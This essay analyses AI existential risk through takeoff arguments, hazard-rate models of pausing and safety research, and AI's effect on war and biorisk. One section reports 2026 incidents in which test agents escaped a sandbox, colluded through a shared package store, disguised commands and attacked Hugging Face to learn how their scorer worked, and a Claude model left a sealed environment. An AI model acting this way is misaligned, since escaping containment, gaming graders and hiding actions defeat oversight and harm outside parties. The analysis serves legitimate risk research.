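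The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will bring such rapid acceleration. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the power of computer chips at the usual pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process can go only as fast as its slowest essential step, and physical limits eventually stop any kind of growth. Faster hardware may also help less than it seems, since exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, as in computer chess. Thorstad adds that such a striking claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it.

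Whether AI progress can accelerate by itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the amount of research AI can do, but each doubling takes k times as much research as the previous one. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the one before it, so progress accelerates by itself only if k is below 2. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take less than four years when k is 1.5 and 33 years when k is 2.5. Thorstad's point about ideas becoming harder to find is a reason to expect a higher k. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If a fifth of research time goes on experiments that AI can't shorten, overall progress can never be more than five times faster.

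*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers several such bottlenecks, including the need to retrain models from scratch and to run experiments that use a lot of computing power. The speaker thinks these might prevent a dramatic acceleration but finds none decisive, and suggests that AI able to automate all AI research might speed up software progress tenfold. Thorstad's objections are weaker against MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument than against the claim he attacks, because their argument doesn't require intelligence to grow without limit. If the pace of research rose tenfold and then levelled off, it would still produce a century of inventions in ten years.

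Evidence from 2026 shows that AI is contributing to its own development, but not that the process can sustain itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduced results about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic adds that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. In September, Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer and that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI, was starting to happen. He had evidence that outsiders lacked, but he also runs a company that benefits if people believe its products are this capable. By November he was proposing limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which suggests he thought it had not yet happened. A faster pace is compatible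 with either value of k, because research can speed up for a while even as each further gain becomes harder.

### Competition and slow institutions

Competition could make the transition more dangerous than the technology alone would. The first company to release a powerful system gains customers and money, and a company that delays its release for testing may lose its position. Each company may therefore run a risk that all of them would prefer to avoid, making q higher than it would be if they could agree to slow down. Amodei concedes part of this when he says that a coordinated slowdown would let companies work on safety without giving up their commercial advantage. Anthropic committed on its own to only one of the three steps he proposed in September, giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. The other two, limits on the pace of progress across the industry and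 agreements between countries, require other parties to act.

Rivalry between governments makes it harder to slow AI development. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leadership called it a "Cold War playbook". But the two governments have accepted some cooperation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents. Amodei also welcomes a White House accord that recommends independent evaluators for the whole industry.

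Amodei also believes that competition can improve safety. He says Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. OpenAI's promise to admit independent evaluators, which came soon after Anthropic's, fits this account, but it is weak evidence about the larger question because admitting evaluators costs much less than holding back a profitable model. More broadly, Amodei objects to treating the risk as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He thinks careful training and good safeguards could make it very small. A survival model can accommodate this by letting q depend on what companies and governments do, but a forecaster then has to predict their behaviour as well as the technology's.

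The argument about institutions starts from a difference in speed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, points out that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a gap:

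G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the relevant capabilities of AI systems, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and stop those systems. The gap between them widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. If a wider gap means more danger, the hazard rate rises until institutions catch up. But there is no agreed scale for either quantity. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, and that a constant gap may already be too wide.

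Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that slow institutions also offer protection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and never escaped human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Methods can improve quickly while adoption remains slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to rearrange their work and regulators demand evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to be trusted with important tasks only after they have done minor ones reliably, and expect much human work to consist of supervising AI. They favour ordinary precautions, such as monitoring AI systems and restricting what each one can access, as well as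 making society better able to withstand failures.

On this view the hazard curve has no sharp peak, because AI adds a series of dangers that arrive slowly enough for people to learn from accidents, as they did with earlier technologies. This addresses the worry about slow institutions fairly well for AI in hospitals, banks and power stations, but it is less reassuring about AI companies themselves, which use their most capable systems before customers do. A system that can gain unauthorised access while its developer is still testing it could do harm before society adopts it.

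### A sudden spike or a slow rise

All of these arguments concern danger during a limited period, but AI could also cause a catastrophe without any single dramatic event. Kasirzadeh distinguishes this accumulative hypothesis from the decisive one, in which abrupt, large-scale events lead to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her examples include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. None of these is existential alone, but a society in which people trust neither the news nor the government may cope much worse with a financial crisis or a war.

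In a survival model, the decisive hypothesis gives a spike in the hazard curve around the time when sufficiently powerful systems appear. People who get past it have left that danger behind. The accumulative hypothesis gives a hazard that depends on two quantities:

h(t) = λ × v(t)

Let λ be the rate at which major shocks strike, and v(t) the chance that a shock at time t causes an unrecoverable collapse. Suppose λ averages one shock per decade, and v starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year as institutions weaken. The cumulative hazard after t years is 0.00005t², so the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent after ten years, 12 percent after 50 and 39 percent after a century. A spike with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the first decade is far more dangerous at first, but the cumulative risk from the slow rise exceeds that of the spike after about 46 years.

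On the accumulative curve, the danger has no natural end, even after developers finish building advanced AI. If v stops rising but never falls, humanity still faces a constant positive hazard. This fits poorly with the time of perils hypothesis, which requires the dangerous period to end, but it could help explain why LEAP's experts expected so much of the danger to come after 2050.

Many of the smaller harms in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis already exist, which counts in its favor. Its weak point is the link between these harms and an irreversible collapse. Damage has to accumulate faster than people repair it, and Kasirzadeh doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie. Societies have often rebuilt trust and institutions after wars and depressions. If they keep doing so, v may rise slowly to a low peak and then fall again.

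### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it had disabled some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability to attack computer systems. It ran them in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they found a way out. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

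The best account of what the agents were trying to do is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test in which each had to exploit a particular software flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 agents did so, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

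These agents already knew how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check their methods. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to give the others information. In about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated, agents had disguised at least one command as another, though only on a small scale.

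METR's evidence has important limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and the investigation mostly covered a single week. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, and OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry. The records were so long that METR had to rely heavily on AI to read them. METR's chief scientist said this AI was "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents it was supposed to assess.

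Other developers have had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic's model Claude left a supposedly sealed environment during a security test and accessed the systems of three real companies. It also describes misuse by militants in Yemen, who used Claude while developing guidance software for rockets but did not succeed in building the weapons.

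The Hugging Face attack is evidence against the comforting expectation that AI will gain important access only after people have decided to trust it, because these agents took access that nobody had given them. But the attack also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on ordinary precautions, since the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in common software. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have detected the unsafe behaviour.

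Such incidents can help to estimate failure rates, but only for particular systems under particular conditions. Nobody has published how many tasks the agents attempted, so the 44 incidents can't be converted into a rate. In the OpenAI case, the number of agents is roughly known, but they did not fail independently. One agent set up the main message board and hundreds of others joined it. Statistically, the attack is closer to one large failure than to 700 separate ones, and a single failure gives only a rough idea of how often to expect another. The impossible tasks and disabled safeguards also make the result harder to apply to normal use.

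A failure rate also differs from an extinction rate because a failure causes extinction only if several further steps follow. Sienicki and Sienicki describe six steps after the initial failure, in which a hazardous process has real effects, spreads widely, continues despite all attempts to stop it, causes a catastrophe across civilisation, overwhelms efforts to preserve or rebuild society, and produces an existential outcome. If each step has a 90 percent chance of following from the one before, the initial failure leads to an existential catastrophe 53 percent of the time. If each has a 50 percent chance, it does so 1.6 percent of the time. The Hugging Face attack had real effects and spread among the agents, but people stopped it, nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal, so it provides little information about the later steps.

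Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could do far more harm, perhaps taking over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast about capability, and humanity could recover even from damage on that scale.

The attack can still change a reasonable estimate of q. Suppose someone had put q at 10 percent and thinks an incident like this is twice as likely if the transition will end in catastrophe than if it won't. Their estimate should rise to 18 percent, or to 12 percent if they think the incident is only 1.2 times as likely. We can't tell from the record of the attack which ratio is right, because that depends on whether the same failures would persist in more capable systems and whether developers would correct them first. The attack may also affect the outcome by serving as a warning. Amodei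 gave it as one of his two reasons for asking the industry to slow down.

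## How speed and safety research change the hazard during AI development

Slowing down makes the transition safer only if people use the extra time to reduce the danger by more than the delay adds. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) built a model to compare the two effects. The model covers most of the AI transition, from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work. In the model, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

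### The hazard equation

Gan writes the hazard rate at time t, in months, as

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here λ(t) is the overall hazard rate, written as h(t) in earlier formulas. F is the capability of the best AI model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and dF/dt is how fast it rises.

The term h(F) is state risk, the monthly danger of using a model of capability F. The longer such a model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Gan assumes that this danger rises with capability because a more capable model is better able to escape control.

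The term k(F) is transition risk per unit of capability gained. It represents the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Multiplying it by dF/dt gives a monthly rate.

S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for aligning and testing models and understanding what happens inside them. Gan measures it by how much it reduces risk, so adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves both kinds of risk for the current model and every later one.

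A slower pace therefore adds state risk and gives S more time to grow. It leaves total transition risk unchanged, because the monthly rate falls in proportion to the extra time. A pause sets dF/dt to zero, which stops transition risk while it lasts, but the models already in use still carry state risk. S grows during a pause only if safety research continues.

To see how the balance can change, suppose state risk is a constant 1 percent a month, transition risk totals 0.2 over the whole period, and capability rises steadily.

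| Monthly growth in S | Catastrophe risk, 18-month transition | Catastrophe risk, 36-month transition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 43% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 16% | 14% |

If safety research achieves nothing, doubling the length of the transition raises the risk by 11 percentage points. If research reduces the hazard at a rate of 0.05 a month, the extra time for research nearly offsets the longer exposure, and at 0.10 a month the slower transition is slightly safer. In this example, safety research affects the risk far more than speed does.

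### Where the 75 and 40 percent come from

Gan takes the main numbers from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group suggests several ways for the US government to slow AI development, and prefers a system based on safety cases, which are arguments that a company's planned work is safe enough to go ahead. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government would cap that risk.

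As an illustration, the group supposes that the transition would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that the safety-case regime would cut this chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. It calculates that each of three leading companies would then create an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month. This is correct for an 18-month transition, since a 40 percent chance equals a cumulative hazard of 0.511, or 0.17 per company. If the regime stretched the transition to 30 months, the average would be nearer 0.6 percent a month.

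These figures are judgements, and the group says it is highly uncertain about how fast the transition will be and how hard alignment is. Its 75 percent estimate is far above the 10 percent median in AI Impacts' latest survey, although that survey covered a wider range of outcomes. The catastrophe is also hard to date, as disempowerment generally is. The AI Futures Project suggests that an early threshold might be the moment when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, and a late one might be the death of a billion people. Governments may have lost the power to intervene long before the world crosses the late threshold.

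### Fitting the value of safety research

To use these numbers, Gan needs to know how quickly safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan works backwards from the 40 percent, by treating the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the very start. During the pause, safety research continues at its usual level. The company then follows its original path a year late. If S grows by m each month, the calculation has three steps:

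1. A 75 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. A year of extra safety knowledge multiplies all of it by e^(−12m).
2. The first model carries a state risk of 0.00235 a month, which falls as knowledge grows. Over the pause this adds 0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12m))/m.
3. The two parts must add up to 0.511, the cumulative hazard of a 40 percent risk.

The solution is m = 0.086, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve months of research multiply the later hazard by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, for a total hazard of 0.511.

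Gan chose m to produce the 40 percent figure, so the model is not evidence that a year of safety research would have this effect. The result is also very sensitive to m. If a year of research removed only 10 percent of later hazard rather than the 64 percent that Gan's fit implies, the same pause would reduce the risk only from 75 to 72 percent.

The fit may also overstate the effect of safety research. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, companies would have reasons to withdraw a model they caught misbehaving, to choose safer but more expensive designs, and to spend more on monitoring. These measures could lower the hazard even if nobody learned anything from them, but Gan's calculation attributes the whole reduction to what researchers learn in the extra year.

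### What a month of delay is worth

Suppose a company pauses briefly and then continues exactly as it would have done. The cumulative hazard that each month of delay saves is

v = m × A − w

where A is the cumulative hazard still ahead and w is the state risk of the model already in use. At the start of Gan's scenario, v is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117. The benefit of waiting is about fifty times its cost.

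This large ratio depends on when the danger comes. Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard arises after capability passes the halfway point. AI also speeds up its own development in the scenario, so that point comes only at month 15.1 of 18. The hazard rate at full speed rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end, when a month at that rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Waiting early on therefore adds little risk and protects against nearly all the danger. By month 15.9, the current model has become so dangerous, and so little hazard remains ahead, that a pause with the usual amount of safety research no longer lowers the overall risk.

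The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late. It argues that going too quickly is most dangerous near the end, and that the AI systems available then could help much more with alignment. Bostrom (2026) similarly finds that in many cases the best strategy is to move quickly towards advanced AI, then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability research computing power, or compute, into safety research. If safety research is equally productive throughout and early knowledge keeps its value, pausing at once is best and reduces the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing at once is still best if research becomes three times as productive by the end. If, in addition, half of what researchers learn about early models no longer applies to the final ones, the best start is month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent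 risk, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once. Pausing too late can add much more risk than the roughly 3 percentage points added here by pausing too early. If productivity stays constant and no knowledge is lost, Gan's formulas imply that a pause starting at month 15 leaves a risk of about 50 percent, compared with 15 percent for pausing at once.

### When delay raises the risk

If safety research produces no useful knowledge, S stays at zero. Gan proves that in that case, permanently cutting the share of compute that goes to capability research raises the total hazard, as long as existing models carry some state risk. This is because the company still takes every dangerous step but spends longer at each level in between, exposed to that state risk.

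In the scenario, companies normally put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. Cutting the capability share to 7.7 percent lengthens the transition from 18 to 30 months. If safety research has no effect, this adds 5.4 percentage points to the risk. A rule that lets companies use only older models for AI research adds 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when state risk is highest.

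A pause can reduce the risk slightly even if nobody learns anything during it, because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months while development stands still. When the company resumes, it passes through the later and more dangerous levels faster. This effect alone means that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, while one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. The benefit depends on transition risk being strictly proportional to speed. If rushing through the later levels makes each step more dangerous, catching up could cancel or reverse the gain. The AI Futures Project has a related worry that compute left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast transition once the agreement ends.

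Companies can also do more safety research without slowing down if they take the compute from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) estimates that doing this mostly early in the period would reduce the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting estimate. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the transition. Every new capability would still arrive on its original date, so there would be no extra exposure to state risk. If the research turned out to be useless, customers would lose those services for no benefit, but the hazard would be no higher than before, whereas slowing capability research could raise it.

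These calculations assume that a regulator can set the pace of development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), also by Gan, applies the model to competing companies.

### A cap on monthly risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both risk and delay. The delay limit is 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. The risk limit is a hazard rate of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month for each. Gan chose this level so that, if safety research works as well as in the fitted scenario, a company that slows down just enough to obey the limit finishes exactly a year late.

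Whether the company can keep its promise depends on the final model. If researchers had no safety knowledge, that model would carry a state risk of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. They must therefore halve the risk 5.8 times before the company can run the model. Putting all compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. At that rate each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes 17.2 months.

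The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. Since 17.2 is 0.57 of 30, safety research must be at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fitted value. Below that level, no policy can keep both promises, however the company divides its compute. The real requirement is higher, because this minimum assumes the company spends all its compute on safety research and so makes no progress in capability.

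Gan also describes a policy that does work if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original development path with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. At a productivity of 0.69, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, and so lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. Gan leaves the question open for productivity between 0.57 and 0.69.

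| Safety research productivity, relative to the fitted value | Can a regulator promise both limits? |
|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown |
| 0.69 or more | Yes, with a year devoted to safety research first |

Gan gets the same two thresholds when the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75, because the limit tightens in proportion. At 10 percent, for instance, the limit is 0.0037 a month for all three companies. The thresholds depend much more on whether lessons from early models still apply to later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, the policy of learning first needs a productivity of 1.07, which is above the fitted value.

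A limit on the monthly hazard rate only weakly limits the total risk. A rate of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a cumulative hazard of 1.476, or a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than at full speed. The policy of learning first does far better only because its hazard rate stays well below the limit for most of the period.

The weakness becomes serious if a regulator enforces the limit without a deadline and safety research is unproductive. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the limit falls 52 months behind and accumulates so much state risk that the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 95 percent. Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent by assuming that the models are less dangerous than in the main scenario. If they are equally dangerous, full speed already carries a 98 percent risk, and the limit makes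 hardly any difference. At half the fitted productivity, whether the limit helps depends on this assumption. The limit raises the risk by 6.6 percentage points if the models are less dangerous and lowers it by 5.4 if they are as dangerous as in the main scenario.

In practice a regulator would see only assessors' estimates of the hazard rate. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their systems safe, and admits that a badly run regime could crowd out approaches that are harder to manipulate. It compares its 1 percent a month with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Aviation regulators can check their estimates against a long record of flights and failures, but nobody has a comparable record for AI takeover.

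### Binder's model of when to deploy

Gan's test of whether a month of delay is worthwhile comes from earlier work, including a simpler model that Damon Binder published in 2021. In Binder's model, humanity can deploy a superintelligent system whenever it chooses. If the system is aligned, humanity is safe for good, and if it isn't, humanity goes extinct. Until then, other dangers threaten extinction at a yearly rate δ. If a(t) is the chance that a system deployed at time t is aligned, the chance of a good outcome is

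e^(−δt) × a(t)

for constant δ. Waiting improves it as long as a(t) grows by a larger proportion each year than the hazard δ takes away.

If the risk of misalignment falls at a steady rate g, the best time to deploy is when that risk has dropped to δ/(δ + g). With δ at 0.1 percent a year and g at 10 percent a year, this is about 1 percent. A civilisation that would face a 10 percent risk if it deployed now should wait about 23 years.

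Anyone who faces more danger than humanity as a whole has reason to accept a higher risk when deploying advanced AI. A government that puts its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year, perhaps because it fears nuclear war, would deploy once the risk of misalignment fell to 9 percent. Publishing a safety technique can therefore make extinction more likely. If the technique cuts the risk of misalignment from 15 to 8 percent, the government will deploy immediately, even though everyone else would be better off waiting until it fell to 1 percent.

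In Binder's model, waiting exposes humanity to danger from everything except the new AI system, while in Gan's the danger comes from AI systems already in use. A decision about the pace of AI development has to account for both. Safety improves with time alone in Binder's model, but in Gan's it depends partly on how much compute companies devote to safety.

### The assumption that danger ends with the transition

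Both models treat a successful transition as the end of the danger. Gan counts hazard only until AI outperforms the best human experts, partly because the AI Futures Project's 75 percent figure covers only that period. In the earlier formula for total cumulative hazard, Gan's model describes H_AI and sets AI's contribution to the residual hazard r to zero.

This produces an abrupt change. At full speed, the hazard rate just before the transition ends is 1.20 a month. Half of that is state risk from the model in use, which alone would give humanity even odds of surviving another five weeks. When the transition ends, the hazard drops to zero, although the same model is still in use. Gan justifies this by arguing that AI this capable, if it is still under human control, could help to align its successors. That may be true, but such help would take time to work, and it would have to work permanently.

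Gan also tries a version in which state risk continues after the transition, with total risk at full speed still set to 75 percent. Delay late in the transition becomes much more valuable, because anything researchers learn then also reduces risk in the years that follow. The monthly cap lowers the risk by 52 percentage points instead of 10.5, and the rule about using older models for research lowers it by 30 instead of 7.

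Even in this version, safety knowledge still keeps growing at the same rate indefinitely. The hazard therefore shrinks by 64 percent a year, and the total hazard after the transition is less than that of 12 months at the initial rate. If knowledge stopped growing while dangerous systems stayed in use, the hazard rate would settle at a constant level, and the chance of surviving indefinitely would be zero however carefully companies had managed the transition.

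## How advanced AI changes the risks from nature, war and engineered disease

Binder's model puts every danger other than the new AI system into a single yearly rate. In reality that rate has several parts, and AI could lower some of them while raising others. The parts also differ enormously in size. McAleese collects Ord's estimates of the chance that each one causes an existential catastrophe:

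| Cause | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made dangers | 1 in 50 |

On these figures, engineered disease is more than 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war and more than 300 times as dangerous as all natural causes combined. AI's effect on biological risk therefore matters far more to the total than its effect on asteroid risk.

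In September 2022, the researcher Carl Shulman gave seven reasons to expect the hazard rate to approach zero within a few centuries, if civilisation survives that long. He was replying to *The discount rate is not zero*, an Effective Altruism Forum post arguing that the rate will stay positive, and Pablo quotes his list in a Forum entry on the time of perils. In brief, the reasons are:

1. Wealth and technology will protect people from all natural disasters.
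2. Detectors, barriers and sterilisation will become cheap enough to use everywhere, and will stop dangerous diseases.
3. Countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to survive the nuclear winter.
4. Cheap local production will let economies regrow after a disruption.
5. Settlements in space will survive disasters that strike only one place.
6. Aligned AI will stop misaligned AI, and many other threats.
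7. Advanced technology will make good policies permanent, for example by letting AI systems police a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

The list describes where technology might end up, so Shulman could be right even if AI raises several of these hazards first.

### Natural disasters

AI could speed up the development of vaccines against new diseases, help astronomers find dangerous asteroids sooner, and help engineers design spacecraft to deflect them. However, a spacecraft that can deflect an asteroid could also be used to push one towards Earth. Supervolcanoes are harder to protect against because nobody knows how to stop an eruption, so people would need to produce enough food under a darkened sky.

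Shulman's claim about natural disasters is plausible, but it matters little for survival over the next few centuries. Ord's total for natural causes is about one in a million a year, which is below the tightest upper bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's track record. Waiting a thousand years for complete protection would lower humanity's chance of survival by about a tenth of a percentage point. Natural hazards would limit how long humanity lasts only if man-made ones fell to a similar level.

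Space settlements protect best against natural disasters, which are a small part of the danger. A volcano, for example, can't destroy two planets. If two settlements each face a 1 percent chance of destruction per century from independent causes, the chance of losing both in the same century is 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of those disasters strike both at once, the chance rises to about 1 in 900. A war between the settlements or a hostile AI system might destroy both.

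### War

AI could change both how often nuclear wars happen and how likely each one is to end civilisation for good.

Shulman's points about nuclear winter and local production concern the chance of recovery. Neutral countries would be much more likely to recover if they could grow food with little sunlight and make their own machines and medicines. With today's supply chains, a country whose factories survived a war might still depend on parts from countries that had been destroyed. AI and robotics could shorten these supply chains. But if AI systems ran the factories, the economy would depend on data centres and power grids, which an enemy could attack.

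AI could make war more frequent by leaving leaders less time to think. If automated systems analyse a warning and recommend a response within seconds, a false alarm could escalate before anyone checks it. Cyberattacks could also disable or deceive warning systems. Anthropic reports that its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it has released, but tests of hacking skill don't show whether AI could get into well-guarded military networks. But better analysis might also catch false alarms that people would have believed. There is little public evidence on whether AI would raise the risk more than it lowers it.

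These changes may not arrive together, because software can spread in weeks while new farms and factories take years to build. Suppose AI first doubles the rate of nuclear war and later cuts the chance that such a war causes permanent collapse to a tenth of its previous value. The hazard from nuclear war would double at first, then fall to a fifth of its original level once the protection exists.

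Treaties enforced by AI systems would reduce the rate of war itself. A reply in the discussion of *The discount rate is not zero* suggests that rival states could jointly build or inspect those systems. This could work if every government trusted the inspections before giving up the weapons it relies on. The spread of weapons makes the task harder. Another commenter points out that a cold war among twenty countries might need much heavier policing than one between two. Twenty countries form 190 pairs, so if each pair were equally dangerous, policing would have to remove about 99.5 percent of the risk to bring it down to that of a single pair.

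McAleese notes that war can also increase the danger from AI, because hostile governments are less likely to cooperate on safety. This indirect effect could easily exceed the direct one. If a war between great powers has a 20 percent chance of happening before the AI transition and would raise q from 10 to 20 percent, the possibility of war adds 2 percentage points to the risk from AI. Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war itself at 0.1 percent.

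### Defences against engineered disease

A strength of Shulman's argument about disease is that air filters and sterilising equipment can work against a pathogen nobody has seen before, even if they don't block all transmission. If each infected person would normally infect five others, the outbreak shrinks once these measures block more than 80 percent of transmission. For a disease as contagious as measles, where each person would infect around fifteen others, they must block about 93 percent.

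But the equipment has to be in place before an attack, in poor countries as well as rich ones. Work so far has concentrated on screening and research, and falls short of the cheap, universal protection Shulman describes. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and a model that the company Radical Numerics says can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to speed up work on vaccines and other medicines. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

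### Whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build

Biological attacks are very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that this is partly because people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise and resources. The worry is that AI could supply the expertise.

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, replies that an attacker must complete a series of difficult steps, most of them physical. If there were seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be about 0.8 percent, and help with only one or two steps would make little difference. But modest help with every step, raising each chance to 70 percent, would raise the chance of completing all seven to about 8 percent.

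By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written tests. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts at solving laboratory problems in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters against dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques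 or gave them protocols.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the three central tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without AI (6.6 percent). This was the main measure, and chance easily explains the difference. AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the results estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

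Raising a step's chance of success from 50 to 70 percent is a 1.4-fold gain, but the gains in the trial apparently did not multiply. Three independent gains of 1.4 would make success at all three central tasks 2.7 times as likely, while the same analysis estimated 1.32. One possible reason is that capable people tend to succeed at every step, with or without AI. Olvera's multiplication also treats the steps as independent, so it may understate a capable attacker's chance without AI.

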